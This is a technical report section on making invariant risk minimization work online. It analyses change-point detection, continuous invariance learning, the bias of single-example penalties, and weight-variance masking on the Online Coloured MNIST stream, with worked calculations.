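A learner that isn't told the change points could try to detect them. In *Online Causal Structure Learning*, Kummerfeld and Danks (2010) compare this with tracking a quantity continuously.

Change-point detection suits a world that is stable for long periods and then changes abruptly. It can run on a stream, but it has to store a substantial part of the recent data. A Bayesian detector, for example, must have kept more than $r$ examples to report that a change probably happened $r$ steps ago. If the world changes slowly, a detector either places boundaries at more or less arbitrary points or finds none.

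Tracking needs no boundaries and almost no memory. After each new value $X_t$, the tracker moves its estimate $E_t$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it:

$$E_{t+1} = E_t + \alpha\,(X_t - E_t)$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the tracker respond faster but also makes its estimate noisier. Suppose colour's agreement rate jumps from 0.8 to 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the estimate covers half the distance in about 69 examples, but it fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.03 even when nothing changes. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the standard deviation drops to about 0.01, but covering half the distance takes nearly 700 examples.

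Kummerfeld and Danks combine the two ideas in a learner that runs fully online. It tracks the covariances between all variables and checks how well each new example fits them. If the fit stays poor for several examples, the learner gives new data more weight, and from time to time it relearns the causal graph. For 20 variables, it stores a table of 400 covariances instead of every past example. They tested it on simulated streams of 2,000 examples in which the causal graph changed halfway through. The learner typically settled on a new graph about 250 examples after the change, while a standard method that pooled all the data found many false links.

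After a change, the tracker gradually discards information about the old environment so that it can describe the new one. IRM has to compare the two, so a tracker used for IRM would have to save a summary of each environment before moving on.

Detection is also difficult because some change points help IRM and others harm it. Huang, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Causal Change Point Detection and Localization*, study a target that depends linearly on some of the inputs. They define a causal change point as a time when that dependence changes, or when the target starts to depend on different inputs. They show that these are a subset of the times at which an ordinary regression changes. IRM benefits from the remaining regression changes, where a spurious relation shifts while the causal one holds. A causal change point is an invalid intervention, as described in the previous section, and using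 it as a boundary could lead IRM to discard the right feature. Huang and colleagues give a loss function that existing algorithms for locating several changes in a sequence can use to find causal change points.

### Testing many boundaries at once

Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, avoid having to choose boundaries at all. Invariant causal prediction is an older method than IRM, built on a similar principle. It tests every subset of the inputs, keeps those that predict the target in the same way in every environment, and returns the inputs that all the surviving subsets have in common. If the assumptions hold and the tests use a 5% significance level, the chance of returning any input that is not a cause is at most 5%. The original version required known environments. The sequential version needs only the order of the data and handles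 each subset as follows:

1. Regress the target on the subset, using the whole record, and compute the residuals, which are the errors that remain.
2. Lay a grid of candidate boundaries over the record. Compare pairs of blocks between grid points to see whether the regression coefficients or the size of the residuals differ.
3. Combine all the comparisons into one number, either their maximum or their sum.
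4. Compute the same number many times for simulated noise, and reject the subset if the real number exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

The grid points need not match the true change points. A block that spans a change mixes two environments, but other blocks lie entirely on one side of it. In simulations with 100 to 500 observations and two randomly placed change points, the test found the causes almost as often with a ten-point grid as with the true change points. For gradual change, Pfister and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the residuals over time instead of using blocks, and test whether the curve differs from zero.

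Using the segments found by a change-point detector as environments is worse than using known intervention times, because the detector has to look only at the target and can therefore miss changes. Choosing segments with the help of the inputs can invalidate the 5% guarantee. An input that is an effect of the target carries information about the target's noise, so grouping by that input can make a stable relationship appear to vary. In one example with 400 observations, only one of two interventions on the inputs was visible in the target. A test that used the visible boundary failed to reject a subset that omitted one of the causes (p = 0.554), while a test that used the fine grid rejected it (p = 0.039). In Coloured MNIST, the two labels are equally common in both training environments, so a detector that looked only at labels would find no changes.

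The method is not online, because every regression and every simulation needs the full record. The number of subsets doubles with each added input and exceeds a million at 20 inputs, although a preliminary selection can reduce the number of inputs. The test assumes a linear relationship with Gaussian noise of constant variance, which is stricter than what IRM requires. In the earlier regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$, the noise in the target doubles from one environment to the other, so with enough data the test would reject every subset, including the correct one, and return no causes. Pfister and colleagues regard this as a strength, because when the assumptions fail the method tends to give no answer instead of a wrong one, but an empty answer is of little use to a learner that has to make a prediction for every example.

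### Gradual change without boundaries

*Continuous Invariance Learning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) treats time as continuous and needs no change points. It first shows what happens to IRM and related methods when each short interval counts as a separate environment.

Lin and colleagues analyse REx, a variant of IRM that penalises differences in loss between environments. If $n$ examples are divided among $T$ environments, the sampling variance of each environment's loss is proportional to $T/n$. Summed over environments, the noise in the penalty grows as $T^2/n$, while the real penalty on a spurious feature grows only as $T$. With enough environments, the noise determines which feature REx selects. For a simple model with one invariant and one spurious feature, they prove that REx prefers the spurious one with probability at least one quarter once $T$ exceeds a certain multiple of $\sqrt{n}$.

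They then divided the two training environments of Coloured MNIST, with 50,000 images in total, into 1,024 smaller ones of about 49 images each. None of these mixed images from the two original environments, so only the size of the groups had changed. The test accuracy of IRMv1 fell to 50.4% and that of REx to 51.7%, which is close to guessing. In the colour example, the digit-only predictor should have no penalty, but if the penalty is simply the square of the gradient measured on 49 examples, noise raises its average to about 0.0046, more than half of the colour-only predictor's true penalty of 0.0075.

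Continuous Invariance Learning reverses the question. IRM asks whether the label can be predicted from the features in the same way at every time $t$. The new method asks whether the label helps to predict the time once the features are known. It trains one model, $h$, to estimate $t$ from the features and another, $g$, to estimate it from the features and the label:

$$\min_{w,\Phi,h}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(w(\Phi(x)), y) + \lambda\left( (h(\Phi(x)) - t)^2 - (g(\Phi(x), y) - t)^2 \right)\right]$$

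The first term is the ordinary loss. The bracket after $\lambda$ measures how much the label improves the estimate of the time. If the features are invariant, the label does not improve the estimate, so the bracket is zero.

In the colour example, let $t = 0$ while colour agrees with the label 80% of the time and $t = 1$ while it agrees 90% of the time. The probability that an example comes from the later period is $0.9/1.7$, or 53%, if its colour and label agree, and $0.1/0.3$, or 33%, if they disagree. Knowing the label as well as the colour therefore helps to identify the period, and colour's penalty is about 0.005. The digit agrees with the label equally often in both periods, so it has no penalty. The method can estimate these quantities well because it groups examples by label, and each label has thousands of examples even if each moment has only one.

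Continuous Invariance Learning reached 67.2% at test on the version with 1,024 environments, compared with 58.3% for the best of nine other methods. Lin and colleagues also built a version with 1,000 environments in which colour's reliability changed over time, either linearly or as a sine wave. For IRMv1 and REx, the table shows the best result from dividing the period into 2, 4, 8 or 16 equal blocks.

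| Method | Linear: training | Linear: test | Sine: training | Sine: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 13.5% | 87.3% | 16.1% |
| IRMv1, best split | 51.0% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| REx, best split | 82.1% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| Continuous Invariance Learning | 57.4% | 57.2% | 69.8% | 59.5% |

The new method did best in both tests, but 57.2% is not far above guessing, and a model that used only the digit could reach 75%. The results varied widely between the five runs, with standard deviations of 6.9 points in the linear test and 8.7 in the sine test. In the linear test, the nearly equal training and test scores suggest that the model had largely stopped using colour but had learned little about the digits. In the sine test, the ten-point drop suggests that it still partly relied on colour.

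Rough boundaries may be enough in some cases. In the preprint, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report another test, with 2,000 artificial examples and a spurious feature whose reliability changed linearly. IRMv1 scored 25.9% with the raw times and 55.4% when the researchers divided the period into four equal blocks. Continuous Invariance Learning scored 61.0%, but the difference between this and the four-block score is smaller than the standard deviation of either result.

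The objective can also miss a feature whose relationship with the label changes over time. Lin and colleagues prove that the penalty is zero whenever knowing the label doesn't change the average estimate of the time, which is a weaker condition than full invariance. Suppose colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in spring, 90% in summer and 80% in autumn. The examples where they agree then have the same average date as those where they disagree, in the middle of summer, so colour is not penalised. The theory allows $t$ to be a vector, and adding the square of the time would expose this pattern, but someone has to anticipate it.

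Continuous Invariance Learning does not need change points, but every example must carry its time $t$, and training draws on examples from the whole period. In a stream, the newest examples all have nearly the same time, so a learner that updated only on them could predict $t$ from the current time alone, and the label would not improve the prediction whichever features the learner used.

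## Why can the penalty not be computed from the latest example?

An online learner cannot compute the IRMv1 penalty from the latest example, even if it knows which environment it is in and when each change happens. The square of one example's gradient is a heavily biased estimate of the penalty in the current environment, and the example provides no information about the penalty in any other environment. Better estimation can remove the bias, but the learner needs memory to account for environments it is not currently in.

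### Squaring one example's gradient

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on a single example with respect to the scalar classifier $w$, evaluated at $w = 1$. Within an environment, $g$ has a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma_g^2$. The IRMv1 penalty is $\mu^2$, the square of the mean. A learner that squares the gradient of one example gets, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma_g^2$$

The extra term appears because positive and negative noise cancel in an average of gradients, but not in an average of squares. Averaging the gradients of $n$ independent examples before squaring shrinks the extra term to $\sigma_g^2/n$.

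The colour example shows how large this bias can be. The calculations below were done for this report. A predictor that uses one feature with logit $a$ has a gradient of $-a(1-\text{sigmoid}(a))$ on an example where the feature agrees with the label, and $a\,\text{sigmoid}(a)$ where it disagrees. The table shows penalties averaged over the two environments for the best colour-only and digit-only predictors on the pooled data. These predictors are 85% and 75% confident, respectively.

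| Predictor | Gradient if feature and label agree | Gradient if they disagree | True penalty | Average one-example penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | −0.26 | +1.47 | 0.0075 | 0.38 |
| Digit only | −0.27 | +0.82 | 0 | 0.23 |

Nearly all of colour's one-example penalty of 0.38 is noise, and the digit's is 0.23 although its true penalty is zero. The one-example penalty is zero only for a predictor that always outputs a logit of zero, which is a probability of 50%. A large $\lambda$ therefore pushes the model towards that predictor. At $\lambda = 20$, roughly where the digit starts to beat colour under the true penalty, the best colour-only predictor under the one-example penalty is only 51% confident.

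The one-example penalty also fails to favour the digit at smaller values of $\lambda$. The largest gradients come from examples where the feature disagrees with the label, and colour disagrees with the label less often than the digit does. Colour therefore has both a lower loss and a lower one-example penalty at any given confidence above 50%. As a result, the best colour-only predictor has a lower total of loss and weighted penalty than the best digit-only predictor at every value of $\lambda$.

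This happens because each gradient is squared before averaging. The average of $g^2$ over two equally large environments is then the same as its average over the pooled data, so the environment labels make no difference. Yoshida and Slavakis square each example's gradient because their method needs a penalty that is linear in the data distribution. To make the environments matter again, they either put extra weight on the largest violation, as described earlier, or add the variance of the penalty across environments. In the colour example, the one-example penalty on colour averages 0.49 in the first environment and 0.28 in the second, while the digit's averages 0.23 in both, so comparing the environments does single out colour.

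With a large image network on Coloured MNIST, the variance version raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%, and the version that stresses the largest penalty raised it to 66.8%. ERM scored 30.9%. However, both versions compare averages over whole environments, so they still need environment labels and many examples.

### Multiplying two independent gradients

Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by drawing two random batches from the same environment and multiplying the gradients of paired examples. If $g$ and $g'$ come from independent examples, their noise is unrelated, and

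$$\mathbb{E}[g\,g'] = \mathbb{E}[g]\;\mathbb{E}[g'] = \mu^2$$

In the first environment of the colour example, colour agrees with the label for both members in 64% of pairs, which gives a product of 0.07. It disagrees for both in 4% of pairs, which gives 2.17, and agrees for only one member in the other 32%, which gives −0.38. Weighted by frequency, these products average to the correct 0.0075.

An online learner could apply this idea by keeping one earlier example, but the two examples must come from the same environment. If they come from opposite sides of a change point, the average product is $0.087 \times (-0.087)$, or −0.0075, so the learner would be rewarded for using colour. The examples must also be independent, and neighbouring examples in a stream often are not. If the digit-only predictor's gradients on successive examples had a correlation of only 0.03, their average product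 would be about as large as colour's true penalty.

Even with independent pairs, the estimate is very noisy. The products have a standard deviation of about 0.38, roughly 50 times the signal of 0.0075, so it takes about 2,600 pairs to bring the standard error of their average down to the size of the signal. The first environment is noisier and requires about 4,200 pairs, while the second requires about 1,400.

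The short program that Arjovsky and colleagues publish uses the data more efficiently. It shuffles the examples from an environment, splits them in half, averages the gradients in each half and multiplies the two averages. The product has the same expected value but much less noise, because it in effect pairs every example in one half with every example in the other.

| Estimate of colour's penalty | Examples needed, $p = 0.8$ | Examples needed, $p = 0.9$ |
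|---|---|---|
| Products of single pairs, standard error equal to the signal | 8,400 | 2,700 |
| Product of two half-batch averages, standard error equal to the signal | 310 | 170 |
| Product of two half-batch averages, standard error a third of the signal | 2,400 | 1,300 |

If the agreement rates were 84% and 86%, the 2,400 examples in the last row would become about 50,000.

Ahuja and colleagues faced the same difficulty when analysing how much data IRM needs. Standard results in learning theory apply to averages over examples, but the penalty is the square of an average, so they had to construct a new estimator for it. The number of examples their guarantee requires grows with the fourth power of the largest possible gradient. Their bound is about 27 million examples for choosing between the colour-only and digit-only predictors at 95% confidence. That many examples would guarantee success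 even in the worst case, but the calculation above suggests that far fewer are necessary.

An unbiased estimate can also be negative, although the true penalty never is. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) reports this as a problem for its optimiser, which balances several objectives and requires non-negative losses. One of its workarounds multiplies negative estimates by a negative constant, which the paper reports is effective in practice, but this brings back a bias. In the colour example, even just replacing negative products with zero would give the digit an average penalty of about 0.085 when the learner uses single pairs.

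Later work studies related losses that apply a non-linear function to an average the learner can only estimate from samples. *Debiasing Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (2023) compares methods that accept the resulting bias with versions that reduce it by extrapolation. Its experiment on invariant learning uses logistic regression in which the learner sees noisy copies of each input and has to average them, which is a different objective from IRMv1.

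Extrapolation in general estimates a quantity from batches of two sizes and uses the difference to cancel the bias. For a square, this leads back to the method in the IRM paper. If $u$ and $v$ are the average gradients of two batches, then

$$2\left(\frac{u+v}{2}\right)^2 - \frac{u^2+v^2}{2} = uv$$

So for this particular penalty, simple extrapolation gives the same estimate as multiplying the two batches (worked here).

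### How small the batches have been in practice

Smaller batches have helped IRM in experiments, though none of the reported comparisons used a batch size close to one. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* that nearly all earlier work on Coloured MNIST used all 50,000 training images for each update. They compared this with batches of about 1,000 for IRMv1 and six related methods. They also tested each model in 19 environments instead of just one, with the share of digits in the "wrong" colour ranging from 5% to 95%.

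| Method | Accuracy, batch of 50,000 | Accuracy, batch of about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.13% | 68.33% |
| IRMv0, which trains the classifier instead of fixing it | 65.39% | 68.37% |
| Mean of all seven methods | 67.02% | 68.44% |

All seven methods improved, and the models became more consistent across test environments. For IRMv1, the gap between the best and worst accuracy fell from 3.4 to 2.0 percentage points. Three techniques designed to improve large-batch training raised the mean accuracy to at most 67.63%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of small batches to the randomness they add, which can help training escape poor solutions.

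However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of batch size. Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings for small batches but kept the original ones for full batches. Full-batch training also made only 500 updates, one per pass over the data, whereas small-batch training made about 9,800, with about 49 in each of 200 passes (calculated here).

A batch of 1,000 images is also large enough to keep the bias small. If half of them come from each environment, squaring the batch average adds only about 0.0005 to the digit's penalty, compared with a true penalty of 0.0075 for colour. Zhang and colleagues plot accuracy against batch size, but they give numbers for this comparison only for the full batch and a batch of about 1,000.

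Experiments on five other datasets used batches of at most 256, without a large-batch comparison. IRMv1 still did much better than ERM on two datasets with artificial shortcuts (64.4% against 41.1%, and 61.5% against 40.4%). On the other three, which use photographs of faces or images in different styles and from different sources, the two methods were within about a percentage point of each other. IRM can therefore work with a few hundred examples per update, but those examples came from several labelled environments.

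### The other environments are absent

Even with unlimited data from its current environment, a learner could not detect that colour is spurious, because ordinary training on that data already brings the penalty there to zero. Training on pooled data likewise brings the penalty computed on the pooled data to zero. The table shows colour's penalty in both environments for predictors fitted to different data (calculated for this report).

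| Data the colour-only predictor has fitted | Confidence | Penalty, $p = 0.8$ | Penalty, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 80% | 0 | 0.019 |
| Both, pooled | 85% | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| Second environment | 90% | 0.048 | 0 |

A learner that has fitted the second environment has a penalty of 0.048 in the first, but no current data to measure it with. When the first environment returns, the learner can measure the penalty and remove it by lowering its confidence from 90% to 80%. Minimising the ordinary loss also lowers the confidence. The penalty therefore makes the learner readjust faster but puts no lasting pressure on it to stop using colour.

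A learner is a partial exception if its steps are so small that a whole environment hardly changes it. Its confidence then stays near 85%, where using colour has a penalty in both environments. If the environments keep returning, its updates over many alternations approximate those of a learner that has both environments at once.

Replacing the IRMv1 penalty does not necessarily solve the problem. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) uses no squared gradient. Its method takes a trial training step on one environment, measures the updated model's loss on another, and changes the original model to reduce that loss. An added term penalises differences between the losses measured this way. The trial step and the measurement use separate data, so an example's noise is not multiplied by itself. But each update needs data from at least two environments for the same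 version of the model, which a plain stream doesn't provide.

### What a running summary can replace

For a linear model with squared loss, the learner does not need to keep old examples. Let the prediction be $v^\top x$, where $v$ is the vector of weights. The gradient in environment $e$ is then

$$g_e(v) = 2\left(v^\top S_e\, v - v^\top c_e\right), \qquad S_e = \mathbb{E}_e[xx^\top], \qquad c_e = \mathbb{E}_e[xy]$$

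$S_e$ contains the average products of the inputs with each other, and $c_e$ contains their average products with the target. In Arjovsky and colleagues' derivation for least squares, the penalty depends on the data only through these averages, known as second moments. The learner can update them after every example, save them when the environment changes, and later compute the old environment's penalty for any new weights.

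The earlier regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$ needs only five numbers per environment (worked here):

| Average of | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1^2$ | 10 | 20 |
| $X_1X_2$ | 10 | 20 |
| $X_2^2$ | 21 | 41 |
| $X_1Y$ | 10 | 20 |
| $X_2Y$ | 20 | 40 |

If the learner then fits the second environment, its weights become 1/21 and 20/21 and its penalty there is zero. From the five numbers it saved in the first environment, it can calculate that these weights give a gradient of 0.91 and a penalty of 0.82 in the first. The causal rule still has zero penalty in both environments.

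The result equals the penalty the learner would have computed from all the old examples. It still contains sampling noise, because the saved averages come from a finite number of examples. The learner can remove the bias by keeping separate averages for odd-numbered and even-numbered examples and multiplying the two gradients. This is the half-batch method without batches, and it also assumes that the examples are independent.

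This takes little memory for small models. A model with 100 inputs needs 5,150 stored numbers per environment, however long the environment lasts. A linear model on the pixels of a 28-by-28 image in two colours would need about 1.2 million, as much as storing about 785 such images. But each example must update the averages of the right environment. If the learner detects a change point late, it will have added examples from the new environment to the old one's averages.

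A similar summary works for other losses if the inputs can take only a few values. For example, when the input is one bit for the digit and one for the colour, the learner can compute the penalty of any predictor from eight counts per environment, one for each combination of digit, colour and label.

This shortcut does not work for neural networks, because they learn the representation as well as the final classifier. A learner can save the second moments of its features, but these describe only the features the network computed at the time. In the colour example, suppose the learner has saved how often its colour feature agreed with the label in the first environment, which was 80% of the time. If training then turns the feature into a mixture of colour and shape, the learner cannot work out from that number how often the new feature would have agreed with the label. It would have to run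 the old images through the new network.

Saving the penalty itself is even less useful. A learner that has just fitted the first environment would record a penalty of zero there, and the record would still be zero after the second environment had raised the true value to 0.048.

With a learned representation, the straightforward solution is therefore to store some labelled examples from each environment and recompute their gradients as the network changes. By the earlier estimate, the first environment of the colour example would need about 300 to 2,400 stored examples, depending on how precise the penalty has to be. That estimate assumes a fresh sample each time the penalty is estimated, but a buffer reuses the same examples, and a large network can learn to satisfy the penalty only on those.

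Even ordinary batch training shows signs of this problem. Bae and colleagues found that IRMv1 generalises much worse when each environment has too little data, even though its training penalty is close to zero. In Yoshida and Slavakis's experiments on Coloured MNIST, the IRMv1 penalty also approached zero by the end of training, but the model performed worse on test data than their modified versions, whose penalties remained higher.

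## Does a learner that sees one example at a time learn to ignore a spurious feature?

A learner that sees one example at a time can learn to ignore a spurious feature, at least when someone supplies the right features in advance. Javed and colleagues showed this on a simulated stream. Their method drops the IRM penalty and tracks how much each weight moves, because the weight on a spurious feature keeps changing as the feature's relation to the label changes. It needs no stored examples, environment labels or change points. They also extended the idea to images, where the network has to find its own features, but their reported runs of that version used data sorted by environment.

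### A stream with a hidden switch

The Online Coloured MNIST test turns Coloured MNIST into a stream. In the simpler version, the learner receives twelve binary features instead of images, ten for the digit and two for the colour. Each group is one-hot coded, so the feature for the current digit or colour is 1 and the others in its group are 0. The targets follow the same rule as in Coloured MNIST, with 25% flipped at random.

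Neighbouring examples resemble each other because the digit stays the same 65% of the time and otherwise moves up by one to five places, wrapping from 9 to 0. Colour agrees with the target either 80% or 90% of the time, and the learner never observes this rate. The rate has a 0.01% chance of switching at each step, so a run of a million steps contains about 100 switches. The learner has only one action, so it cannot make its own interventions.

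Javed and colleagues compared four ways of training a linear model on this stream:

- Plain online learning minimises the loss on the latest example.
- Online IRM adds the IRM penalty but computes it from the latest example, which makes it mostly noise.
- Oracle IRM receives separate batches from the 80% and 90% environments at every update, so it relies on the hidden rate.
- The weight-variance method is their own.

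They then stopped all learning and tested each model for 100,000 steps on the seen part of the stream and another 100,000 on an unseen part where colour matches the target only 10% of the time.

| Method | Uses the hidden rate | Accuracy, seen part | Accuracy, unseen part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain online learning | No | 85.03% | 10.01% |
| Online IRM | No | 85.01% | 9.99% |
| Oracle IRM | Yes | 75.01% | 75.00% |
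| Weight-variance method | No | 75.00% | 75.01% |

We would expect these figures from models that either follow colour completely or ignore it completely. Given the target, colour and digit are independent, so the best predictor adds their log-odds. The digit contributes ±1.10, while colour contributes ±1.39 when it agrees with the target 80% of the time and ±2.20 when it agrees 90% of the time. Colour therefore determines the prediction when the two conflict, and a learner that uses both makes the same yes-or-no predictions as one that uses only colour. Both are right 85% of the time on average in the seen part and 10% of the time in the unseen part. A learner that uses only the digit is right 75% of the time in both parts, ten points lower on the seen part.

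The test needs the unseen part because the two methods that relied on colour would look best on the seen part alone. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that the usual measures for models trained on a sequence of tasks, such as average accuracy, do not show whether a model succeeded through robust or spurious features.

Tuning did not fix plain online learning or online IRM. Javed and colleagues tried learning rates and regularisation strengths from $10^{-7}$ to 100. Every run either relied on colour or, when the regularisation was too strong, learned nothing and scored about 50% in both parts.

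### Why a replay buffer did not help

Online IRM has no environment labels. It also receives examples only from the current environment, and successive examples are alike. To test whether memory would help, Javed and colleagues added a replay buffer and drew examples from it at random. A buffer of 100,000 examples spans about ten environments, and one of 500,000 spans about 50, so both buffers contain many examples from each agreement rate.

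| Buffer size | Accuracy, seen part | Accuracy, unseen part |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 85.01% | 10.00% |
| 500,000 | 85.02% | 9.98% |

The buffer supplied data from both environments and broke up the runs of similar examples, yet the model relied on colour as much as before. Neither a lack of old data nor the instability of learning from consecutive examples can therefore explain the failure on its own. Unlike Oracle IRM's data, the buffer's examples were not sorted by environment. Oracle IRM also used batches of 1,024 examples, but larger batches would not have helped the replay version, because the ERM solution has no penalty on a batch that mixes the two environments.

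If a learner kept the examples in order and divided a buffer of 100,000 into consecutive stretches of 1,000, about nine in ten stretches would each come from a single environment (calculated here). The learner could then compute a penalty within each stretch. The experiment did not include such a buffer, so its result applies only to shuffled memory.

### How moving weights reveal a spurious feature

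Javed and colleagues call a feature $f_i$ spurious if $\mathbb{E}[y \mid f_i = 1]$, the expected target when the feature is active, changes slowly over the stream. This definition resembles the IRM condition, with distant stretches of time in place of labelled environments. They avoid calling the remaining features causal, because a relation that has been stable so far may fail in a part of the world the learner has not yet reached.

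The learner fits a logistic regression and updates its weights after each example, with learning rate $\eta$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla \ell_t(w)$$

If a feature's relation to the target is stable, its weight should settle near a fixed value, but if the relation keeps changing, the weight changes with it. In the colour example, the ideal weight for colour moves between 1.39 and 2.20 at every switch, while the ideal weight for the digit stays at 1.10.

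To measure this movement, the learner keeps a running mean $u_i$ and a running variance $v_i$ for each weight $w_i$. It updates them only when the feature is active:

$$u_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha\, u_i + (1-\alpha)\, w_i$$

$$v_i^{\text{new}} = \beta\, v_i + (1-\beta)\,(w_i - u_i^{\text{new}})(w_i - u_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the fractions of the old values that the learner keeps, 0.999 and 0.9999 in the experiment. The product in the second rule equals $\alpha(w_i - u_i)^2$, so $v_i$ grows whenever the weight $w_i$ is far from its recent mean $u_i$. The learner stores two extra numbers per feature, however long the stream runs.

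The learner then hides the features whose weights move most. It multiplies each feature by a mask, $\text{sigmoid}(g_i)$, where $g_i$ starts at zero. After 500,000 steps, it begins to update the masks once every 50,000 steps:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{v_i - \bar v}{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \cdots + v_n^2}$$

$\bar v$ is the average variance over all $n$ features. A feature with above-average variance fades, and the others become stronger.

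To check the measure, Javed and colleagues scaled the twelve variances to add up to 1 and compared them with the gradients of the Oracle IRM penalty, scaled in the same way. The two colour features accounted for at least 80% of the total under both measures. When the researchers recomputed the variances on examples drawn at random from a buffer of 500,000, the colour features' share fell to at most 15%, below the 17% that two of twelve features would have if all the variances were equal.

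Shuffling removes the signal because it removes the switches between environments. In random draws from a buffer that spans about 50 environments, colour agrees with the target roughly 85% of the time throughout training. The colour weight settles near the matching log-odds, 1.73, and stays there. Random sampling usually makes training more stable, but here the instability was evidence that colour is spurious.

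### The decay rates depend on how long environments last

With $\alpha = 0.999$, the running mean has a memory of about 1,000 updates, or 2,000 steps of the stream, because each colour is active in half of the examples. The running variance has a memory of about 10,000 updates, or 20,000 steps. An environment lasts 10,000 steps on average, which is between the two. After a switch, the mean takes a few thousand steps to catch up with the weight. This lag produces a burst of variance, which stays in the running estimate for about two environments.

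These settings would work less well on other streams. The table is based on the assumption that the colour weight moves to its new ideal value immediately after each switch, which would give the weight a variance of 0.16 around its long-run mean (all figures calculated here).

| Average length of an environment | Average of $v$ for a colour feature | Share of a burst left after one such length |
|---|---|---|
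| 1,000 steps | 0.13 | 95% |
| 10,000 steps | 0.047 | 61% |
| 100,000 steps | 0.006 | 0.7% |

The assumption is generous in the first row, because a learner with a small learning rate could not adapt to a switch every 1,000 steps. In the last row, the mean is close to the weight for nearly the whole environment, and little effect of one switch remains by the next. At one example per minute, a three-month season lasts about 130,000 steps, so the result for a seasonal stream would be slightly worse than the last row.

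A longer memory for the mean fixes this. With $\alpha = 0.99999$ and environments of 100,000 steps, the mean would stay between the two values of the weight, and the average of $v$ would return to 0.13. The variance could then have a shorter memory than the mean, as the paper's text requires ($\beta < \alpha$), although the values it gives have $\beta > \alpha$. Both arrangements can work, but on different streams, so whoever sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ needs a rough idea of how often the environment changes, even though the method does not require the times of the changes.

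Javed and colleagues also give two inconsistent descriptions of the training run. In the main text, it lasts a million steps and masking starts halfway through. In the appendix, it lasts five million steps and masking starts after three million. The learner would have experienced about 50 switches before masking began under the first description, and about 300 under the second. If every switch were a change of season, masking would begin after about 12 years or 75 years.

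The appendix also lists 1,000 updates in total for Oracle IRM but starts its penalty only after 2,000, so the penalty would never apply. The total is probably a misprint for 5,000, since Oracle IRM also used slightly more examples than the online method, according to the appendix, and 5,000 batches of 1,024 examples come to 5.12 million. The paper does not specify which description applies to the published accuracies.

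The two descriptions also use different rules for the masks. The rule in the main text compares each variance with the average, so it hides the features with the noisiest weights even when no relation is changing. It also takes larger steps when the variances are small, because halving all the variances doubles the change in $g_i$. A hidden feature's weight hardly moves, so its variance should eventually fall below the average and the rule begin to restore the feature.

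The appendix instead subtracts a multiple of $v_i$ from $g_i$ at every step, so a hidden feature stays hidden even if its relation to the target becomes stable. Neither rule's weakness appears in the results. According to the appendix, the online method reached the best solution with 32 of 36 combinations of settings, and Oracle IRM with 28.

### Learning features from images

The masks can hide a colour feature only if the learner has a separate feature for colour. With raw images, the network has to build its own features, and a feature may combine colour and shape. The variance $v$ could also guide how the network builds features, but ordinary gradient training is impractical here. Javed and colleagues note that an accurate estimate of $v$ can take thousands to millions of steps, and a gradient would have to pass back through all of them. Stopping the calculation after a fixed number of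 steps would miss any change that takes longer to appear.

They use a random search instead, which they call perturbation with backtracking:

1. Change a small share of the weights that compute the features, setting each one to 0, +1 or −1.
2. Relearn the final linear layer on the new features, and measure the running loss and the sum of all the variances $v_i$.
3. Keep the change if the measure improved, and otherwise restore the old weights.

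The search alternates between reducing the variances and reducing the loss. To reduce the variances, it changes the first layer, which consists of four filters of three by three pixels. To reduce the loss, it changes the second layer, which turns the filtered image into 100 binary features. This division probably helps because, if the filters respond to red and green in the same way, no later change to the second layer can recover the colour information.

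According to the paper, each accepted change is guaranteed not to reduce performance, but this holds only for the measure in use at that moment. A change that reduces the variances by erasing part of the digit counts as an improvement, and the search has to recover the lost accuracy in its next steps.

The image test uses pictures reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, and colour agrees with the target 76% or 99% of the time instead of 80% or 90%. This makes the change in colour's relation to the target 2.3 times as large. Oracle IRM appears twice because the results include the two best of the 50 configurations tried. The results are averages over ten runs.

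| Method | Accuracy, seen part | Accuracy, unseen part |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle IRM, first configuration | 64.78% | 63.87% |
| Oracle IRM, second configuration | 73.76% | 63.10% |
| Perturbation with backtracking | 68.83% | 68.73% |
| Perturbation with backtracking, agreement fixed at 85% | 84.01% | 13.99% |

With backtracking, accuracy was almost the same in both parts, so the model hardly used colour. Its accuracy was about six points below the 75% it could reach by reading the digit perfectly. Javed and colleagues were surprised that backtracking beat Oracle IRM and suspect that more careful tuning would close the gap.

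The last row is a control that repeated the search with the same settings, except that colour now agreed with the target 85% of the time throughout. The model went back to using colour. The search therefore discards colour when colour's relation to the target changes, rather than in general, as it might if the network handled colour poorly.

None of these image runs was online. Relearning the final layer after every change would have taken too long, so the researchers say they "cheat". They fitted one linear predictor to a batch from the 76% environment and another to a batch from the 99% environment, then used the sum of squared differences between the two sets of weights in place of the online variance. They also measured the loss on random samples instead of tracking it over the stream. The variance calculation therefore used the hidden agreement rate, which Oracle IRM also uses.

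The argument that an online version would work rests on a comparison over 100 perturbations, in which the offline and online variances had a correlation of 0.91. This correlation is strong but leaves about 17% of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other. The search has to decide whether one small change raised or lowered the sum of the variances, and the differences probably shrink as the search goes on. The correlation does not show how often the online measure would lead to the wrong decision.

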